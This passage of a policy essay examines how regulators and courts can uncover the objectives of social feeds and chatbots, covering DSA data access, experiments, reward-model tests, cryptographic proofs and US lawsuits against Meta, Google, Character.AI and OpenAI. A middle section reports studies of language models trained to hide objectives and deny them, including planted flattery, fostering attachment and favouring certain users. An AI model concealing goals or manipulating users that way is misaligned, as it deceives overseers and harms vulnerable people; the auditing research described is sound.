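Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. The part covering public data has applied since 2023. To get non-public data, researchers must pass a vetting process that the Commission specified in July 2025. They must apply through a portal that opened that October. In principle, they could request data on what each user saw and did, which would let them study millions of real accounts.

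Researchers' access to platform data has been slow. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evidence that platforms are delaying or refusing requests for public data. The rules also require researchers to specify the data they need, and the paper warns that they may not know enough about a company's records to do so. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers need a grant to pay for the long process of applying for data, but they often need data to win that grant.

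The data can be incomplete too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces returned months later. By then, users or platforms had removed some posts, and some accounts had become private. An inspector studying harmful posts should save them immediately, since they may be the most likely to disappear.

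Even complete data can't show what would have happened under a different objective. To find that out, the company has to randomly assign users to different versions of the feed, as it already does in its own tests. An inspector could ask for past results or order a new test. The company would still run any new test, so the inspector should control the random assignment and receive the raw logs.

A two-week test will miss slow effects. Suppose a new ranking gradually shifts users' tastes, adding 0.1 minutes of night use per user each week, and night use normally has a standard deviation of 30 minutes across users. The table shows how many users each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

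| Length of test | Added night use | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.2 minutes | About 350,000 |
| 52 weeks | 5.2 minutes | About 520 |

This is the argument for the year-long groups that Moehring and colleagues propose, in which some users stay on an older version of the feed. At the end of the year, the inspector could also show both groups the same posts to check whether their preferences have shifted.

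People who dislike a feed may leave it, which makes the remaining users look more satisfied than the original group was. The comparison should therefore include everyone assigned at the start, so the inspector has to survey people who have quit as well. An older version may also lack a safeguard that the company already knows works, as TikTok's control group reportedly did, so the inspector needs a rule for ending the test early.

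### Inside the company

A company's source code can reveal little about what its system optimises. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter's 2023 code release left out the trained models and the data behind them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined a 2025 release and found that the code contained default values, but X set the real ones while the system was running and could vary them between experiment groups. The code also relied on outside services that the release did not include. An inspector therefore needs the settings in use on a particular day for a particular group of users.

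Published settings can at least reveal a change in what a company optimises for. X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in its August 2026 settings, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). These figures are hard to interpret without typical probabilities.

For a chatbot, the reward model is more useful to an inspector than the code. The inspector could write 500 pairs of replies that give the same facts, one flattering and one blunt, and compare their scores. If the flattering replies usually score higher, training on that reward model will encourage flattery. This test is quick and needs no users, but it finds only the biases the inspector thinks to look for. A company may also combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, so testing one reward model may miss part of the objective.

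Training logs show which data and rewards the company used and when. If the company has kept earlier versions of the model, an inspector can also compare them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this by running two versions on ordinary web text and listing the words that the newer one is more likely to produce than the older one. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated passages. The method needs only the models' output probabilities, so a company could allow it without handing over the parameters.

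Records of launch decisions may be the best evidence of all. Suppose they cover 80 changes on which two measures disagreed:

| Effect in the test | Changes tested | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use rose, satisfaction fell | 40 | 30 |
| Daily use fell, satisfaction rose | 40 | 4 |

These managers are pursuing daily use, whatever the mission statement says. An inspector would have to rule out other explanations for their decisions, such as computing costs, and managers who expect an inspection may stop keeping records of their reasons. Court discovery can also uncover such records.

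### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a language model had learned to conceal. They first taught the model a list of 52 supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them, and finally trained it not to admit this. The resulting model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly; for example, it recommended bottled water too often.

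Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it messages, and failed. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that conversation alone may not be enough to find a model's objective.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The developers had used this task while building the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

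Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of hidden behaviour in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to confess it, and let an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that needed no internal access.

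Two of the planted behaviours are relevant to companion chatbots. One model flattered every user, and another secretly tried to make users attached to it. The investigator found both reliably by talking to the models, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary replies. Behaviour that depended on the user was much harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely noticed until it had a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user. These messages often mentioned Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. An inspector trying to find out whether a chatbot singles out lonely users would face the same difficulty.

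These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, because the AuditBench investigator could not search the training data. Together, they suggest that a regulator should ask for a model's training data before its parameters. The investigator was also a small model by current standards, Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models would probably do better.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) identified internal features behind three planted objectives, including promotion of a fictional brand of mousse. Suppressing those features switched the behaviour off. But according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), such results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and it is unclear whether they carry over to natural behaviour.

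Asking the model directly is a poor substitute. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that nobody had given a secret goal. Four of its answers were false confessions.

### Proving which model ran

Even if an inspector approves a model, the company could run a different one. Cryptography makes it possible to check which model was run without making the model public. The company first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the model that can't later be matched to another model. Whenever it ranks posts, it can then prove that the scores came from running the committed model on the stated inputs. A "zero-knowledge" proof lets anyone check this without learning the model's parameters.

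In 2023, the computer scientist Daniel Kang demonstrated such a proof for Twitter's ranking model, after the company had published its ranking code but not the trained weights (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk has since promised to invite outside reviewers to check that X's running system matches its public code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Proofs could provide that check every day, without anyone having to trust reviewers.

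*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) measured the cost of auditing a small film recommender. Checking whether the system had pushed a film down the ranking cost $0.42 with an allowed error of five percentage points, and $10.59 with an allowed error of one point. The first check used 600 samples and the second 14,979, at about 0.07 cents each. Retraining the model with proofs throughout, to see how different inputs would change its recommendations, cost $8,456.

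At 0.07 cents each, proving all 20 billion daily views in the earlier example would cost $14 million a day, and a real feed would cost more because it uses a far larger model. But a regulator doesn't need to check every view. If a company used an unapproved model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The company would have to commit to its results before learning which requests the regulator had picked.

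Proofs of a chatbot's computation have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and proposes a faster check that examines only samples of the computation. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token exchange (roughly 3,000 words) with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text.

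Sable also requires the company to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the parameters hidden, but by default each proof checks only one token.

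Proving how a company trained a model is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, it took 131 seconds to prove the operations its method covers on a 512-token sample. At that rate, a billion training tokens would take one machine about eight years, so inspectors would have to rely on spot checks here too.

None of these proofs shows that a model is benign. If a company commits to a feed trained to keep teenagers awake and then runs exactly that feed, every proof will be valid. A proof of training can establish which data and formula the company used, but not why it chose them or whether the data were sound. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against manipulated data. Cryptography is therefore most useful for making sure that a company doesn't swap a model for another after an inspector has examined it by other means.

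### When a company replaces a banned signal

Suppose a law bars a video app from using watch time, so the company trains its feed to predict whether each user will return the next day. Companies already tune feeds for both return visits and session length, as another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes, so the change would be easy. The numbers below are invented.

| Video | Minutes watched | Chance of return next day | "Worth my time" |
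|---|---|---|---|
| Part 3 of a cliffhanger serial | 6 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Cooking lesson | 4 | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| News summary | 2 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The new objective puts the videos in the same order as the old one, so the company has obeyed the rule without changing this user's feed. Some of the methods would reveal more of this than others.

| Method | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|
| Test accounts | The serial still comes first, but not why |
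| Donated data | People watch about as much as before, but not why |
| Platform data under Article 40 | The same pattern across many users; the new signal only if the data include it |
| Randomised test | How much watching falls when the company removes the new signal |
| Long-term group on the old feed | Whether the ban has reduced watching at all |
| Training data and code | The new signal, immediately |
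| Launch records | Possibly that managers chose it because it preserved watch time |
| Cryptographic proof | Nothing wrong, because the company is running the model it declared |

To measure how much of the old effect survives, the inspector would need three random groups. Suppose people watch 50 minutes a day on the old feed, 47 on the new one and 35 on a feed that uses neither signal:

share of the effect kept = (47 − 35)/(50 − 35) = 80%

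The company could reply that people return to an app because they value it, which may be partly true. If the law bans only watch time as a training objective, the company wins the argument even though the ban has achieved little. If the law limits the effect on use, the 80% figure is strong evidence against the company.

### Powers to demand documents and inspect

Most of the useful methods require the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Article 69 of the DSA allows the Commission to enter a very large platform's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms and business practices. Article 72 allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms, require the company to keep documents, and appoint outside experts to help. These powers are broad enough to cover reward models, experiment results and launch metrics, but officials need to know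 to ask for them.

A company that refuses an inspection or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. If it resists an inspection that the Commission has ordered, the Commission can add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it resists. The 1% fine alone might not deter a company with damaging records, because the maximum fine for breaking the DSA's main duties is 6%. But after a year of resistance, the two penalties together could also reach 6% of annual turnover, and the company would still face the original case.

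In the United States, the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting a particular breach. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how they make money from engagement, how they process what users type, how they use personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm before and after release. Answers to the first question could reveal a lot about objectives. But the published list of questions doesn't mention reward models or launch metrics, and the orders didn't go to smaller companion apps such as Chai, which has openly trained for longer conversations.

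Legal powers to inspect a company are of little use without people who can interpret the evidence. Inspecting a feed would require engineers to find the live settings, statisticians to check the experiments, and psychologists to judge which effects matter. A small national regulator may be unable to afford a team like the one the Commission used for the TikTok case. AI auditors could reduce the work, but people would still have to check their conclusions. If each AI audit has a 13% chance of finding a hidden objective, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten independent audits will find it, but someone then has to work out which audit is right.

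A company that retrains its feed every day may delete the version that caused the harm long before an inspector arrives. The Commission should therefore use its power to make companies preserve documents at the start of an investigation, and ask for saved models and experiment logs as well as emails.

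## Lawsuits over design choices

In the United States, people who sue a company can obtain many of the records an inspector would want. During discovery, before trial, they can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In 2026 claimants used this power to show a jury Meta's goals for how much time users spent on its platforms. A lawsuit can therefore expose a company's objective, but usually only after someone claims that it has harmed them.

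### From a design choice to damages

Suppose a teenager sues the company behind a video app for negligence, claiming that the app's feed kept her awake for two years and made her ill. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that she was harmed, and that the breach caused the harm.

| Step | What she must show | Useful evidence | The company's likely answer |
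|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company owed its users reasonable care in designing the app | Company research that predicted harm to teenagers | It only hosts other people's videos |
| Design choice | A careful company would have chosen a different design | Targets for time spent; safer designs that managers rejected | The design is standard, and most users like it |
| Causation | The design was a substantial cause of her illness | Her usage logs, medical records and expert witnesses | Trouble at home or an earlier illness caused it |
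| Damage | She suffered a harm that the law compensates | A diagnosis and the cost of treatment | She would have needed the treatment anyway |

A claim for defective design follows similar steps, but it concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Courts typically ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, or whether a safer design was feasible. Some judges doubt that an app is a "product", so claimants often plead negligence as well.

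A target for time spent helps mainly with the second step, because it shows that the company wanted heavy use. It does little to prove causation, since this teenager might have stayed up anyway. A company experiment in which teenagers slept longer without autoplay would be much better evidence of causation.

### Why claims avoid users' posts

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under the test New Mexico's courts use, it blocks a claim if the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. A claim that Instagram should have removed a particular post about dieting would probably fail. A claim that Instagram sent a 13-year-old notifications all night has a better chance, because it doesn't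 depend on what anyone posted.

The New Mexico Department of Justice says this is why it chose not to sue Meta as a publisher. Other courts had already accepted claims that did not treat a platform as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly finding that Section 230 does not cover algorithms either.

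Companies reply that nobody scrolls endlessly through dull posts, so design can't harm anyone without content. Claimants who get past Section 230 may also still face a First Amendment defence. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, let a claim against TikTok proceed despite Section 230 because it considered TikTok's recommendations the company's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Davila declined to treat engagement-driven feeds as expressive, which helps claimants, but higher courts have yet to settle the question.

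### K.G.M. against Meta and Google

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, sued over Instagram and YouTube, which she had used since childhood. Her suit was a bellwether case, a test trial that helps the parties in many similar suits judge what their claims are worth. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the court heard she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She said that beauty filters and recommended posts had made her anxious about her looks, and that she had developed body dysmorphia, depression and suicidal thoughts.

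Zhao describes a 2015 discussion inside Meta about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on its services. Jurors also saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals for increasing the time users spent. He testified that Meta had since changed its approach. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficulties on her life at home. The goals alone could not decide the case, because they applied to every user and most users did not become ill.

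In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, which equals roughly 36 minutes of its 2024 profit. Google's was $1.8 million. The threat lies in the number of claimants, because Meta would owe $8.4 billion if 2,000 others each won as much from it.

The companies asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says she refused in June. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

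### New Mexico's evidence on causation

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times by misleading young users about risks. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public.

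His ruling of 6 August, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), draws on documents that no disclosure rule would have produced:

- A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.
- A 2022 presentation on late-night use reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.
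- A 2023 presentation said that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

The last of these is close to an admission about the objective itself. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta could instead optimise for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods.

Causation was a harder question. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and published research to estimate that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among those with at least one concern, the share was 21%. Meta's experts answered that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

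Ward's figures are useful, but a survey taken at one time can't show by itself whether social media made teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers used more social media. The estimates also concern social media in general, so they don't show how much of the harm came from Meta's platforms, or how much would have remained if Instagram had ranked posts by something other than engagement.

The same figures would help an individual claimant much less than they help a state, which can seek a remedy for the whole group. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. If social media caused the condition in 21% of the affected teenagers, the chance that it did so in one picked at random is about one in five. Even Ward's highest estimate, 40% for disordered eating among middle-school students, is below that threshold. An individual such as K.G.M. therefore needs evidence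 about her own history.

New Mexico also did not have to show that Meta was the only cause. Biedscheid held that a substantial contribution was enough, even though rival platforms, poverty and violence also affected young people. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares this to the rule that a defendant who injures someone with a fragile skull must pay for the full injury.

### What the New Mexico court ordered, and what it left alone

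Meta argued by analogy that a court can make a polluting factory stop its emissions but should not shut the factory down. Judge Biedscheid accepted the analogy, treating the platforms as the factory and the harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared responsibility.

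| Part of the service | What the court ordered for New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Suggested accounts | Do not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it |
| Messages | Prevent adults from messaging minors they have no connection to |
| Time | Limit under-18s to 90 hours a month |
| Meta's chatbots | Prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
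| Objective of the ranking algorithm | No change |

Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order sets a time limit of 90 hours a month and requires warnings. The limit works out to three hours a day, so it would affect only the heaviest users. The rule on suggested accounts restricts what the algorithm may output, but the algorithm can still optimise every other suggestion for engagement.

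New Mexico had also sought fundamental changes to Meta's algorithms, and Meta warned that it might withdraw from the state, the Associated Press (2026) reported in May. The judge granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms" (Green, 2026, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*).

Biedscheid reasoned that making one company change autoplay and infinite scroll could unfairly disadvantage it against its rivals. He also said an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment because these features affect how people see content. Section 230 had failed as a defence to the claim, but it still limited the remedy.

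In *Lessons from New Mexico*, Calvert (2026) argues that states should not use nuisance law to make judges redesign services that carry speech. This objection is strongest against orders about which posts to promote, which the judge largely avoided, and weaker against a limit on night-time notifications. Meta said it would appeal. If it posts a bond, the five-year compliance period pauses during the appeal.

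### The states' settlement with Meta

Dozens of other states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. The trial began on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's office, and Meta settled during the second week. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, while Texas settled separately for over $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes that just the four states at trial had sought about $200 billion.

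*Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its rivals adopt similar protections. The guaranteed part averages $1.21 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2024 profit. Linking the rest to rivals' behaviour responds to the competitive problem that worried Biedscheid, since Meta loses fewer teenagers to other apps if those apps have limits too, but it also means Meta saves $5 billion if its rivals refuse to adopt them.

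The settlement also changes the product. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes a stricter time limit than New Mexico's. Such a limit restricts the time teenagers spend without changing the objective of maximising it. A feed could still maximise minutes up to the cap, and a teenager who now spends 40 minutes a day could spend much more before reaching it. A federal judge has approved the judgment, so the states can ask a court to enforce it.

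*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. EPIC also thinks the underlying data practices still need attention.

### Chatbots' words as speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. She alleged that the company designed the characters to seem human and to keep children attached.

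The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, partly because users have a right to receive speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression. She also let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

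The ruling binds no other court, and it left the company free to raise the argument again with more evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question. Both sides have reasonable arguments, since a model has no opinion to express, but its developers choose how it should behave, and readers may have an interest in what it writes. A claim about rewarding longer conversations avoids some of this difficulty because the court can uphold it without punishing any particular reply.

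Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbots than for feeds. The company's own model writes the reply, so it is hard to argue that the words came entirely from someone else.

Several families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, filed the first suit over a death. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and rushed its safety testing. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, some over delusions and breakdowns rather than deaths. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death and says he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. Judge Biedscheid was not persuaded by a similar argument from Meta and thought teenagers could reasonably be expected to misuse chatbots, though his view doesn't bind a court in California.

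The Raine case also shows how precisely a claimant must connect a training decision to an injury. Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the reward signal in that update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents need evidence about the earlier version, which was sycophantic too.

Plaintiffs who win may not receive much money either. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Even if the whole sum went to injured users, it would cover only five awards as large as K.G.M.'s, and lawyers and secured lenders are usually paid first. Buyers in such sales typically don't take on the seller's debts, so the chatbot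 can keep operating while claimants share whatever money is left. They could recover more if they can also hold a wealthier company, such as Google, responsible.

### Better evidence, but late and without a standard

Discovery produced much more specific evidence about Meta's objectives than the terms and conditions that the DSA requires. But lawyers select documents to win a case, so an alarming slide may not represent what a company usually did. Settlements also cut the process short. The states' trial ended in its second week, and evidence the lawyers had not yet presented may stay private.

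Lawsuits give companies another reason not to study harm, since Meta's own presentation on late-night use helped New Mexico's case. Courts could weaken that reason by treating failure to investigate an obvious risk as negligence in itself.

New Mexico waited 32 months for its judgment, and the other states waited 34 months for their settlement. The European Commission's cases against TikTok have been open for about as long and are still unfinished. The jury in Los Angeles saw emails more than ten years old. Meta changed its protections for teenagers during the New Mexico litigation, so a pending suit can have some effect before judgment, but such changes don't help people already harmed.

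Damages give a company a financial reason to replace an engagement objective if it expects them to exceed what the objective earns over a safer one. If the objective earns an extra $1 billion a year, expected damages of $300 million a year would not be enough, but $2 billion would. Even then, the company's engineers could not tell from the K.G.M. verdict whether to cut the weight on comments, stop tuning for daily use or just turn off autoplay at night. Biedscheid heard several alternative objectives described in court and ordered none of them. He wrote that regulating industry-wide features such as infinite scroll requires action by the legislature or the executive.
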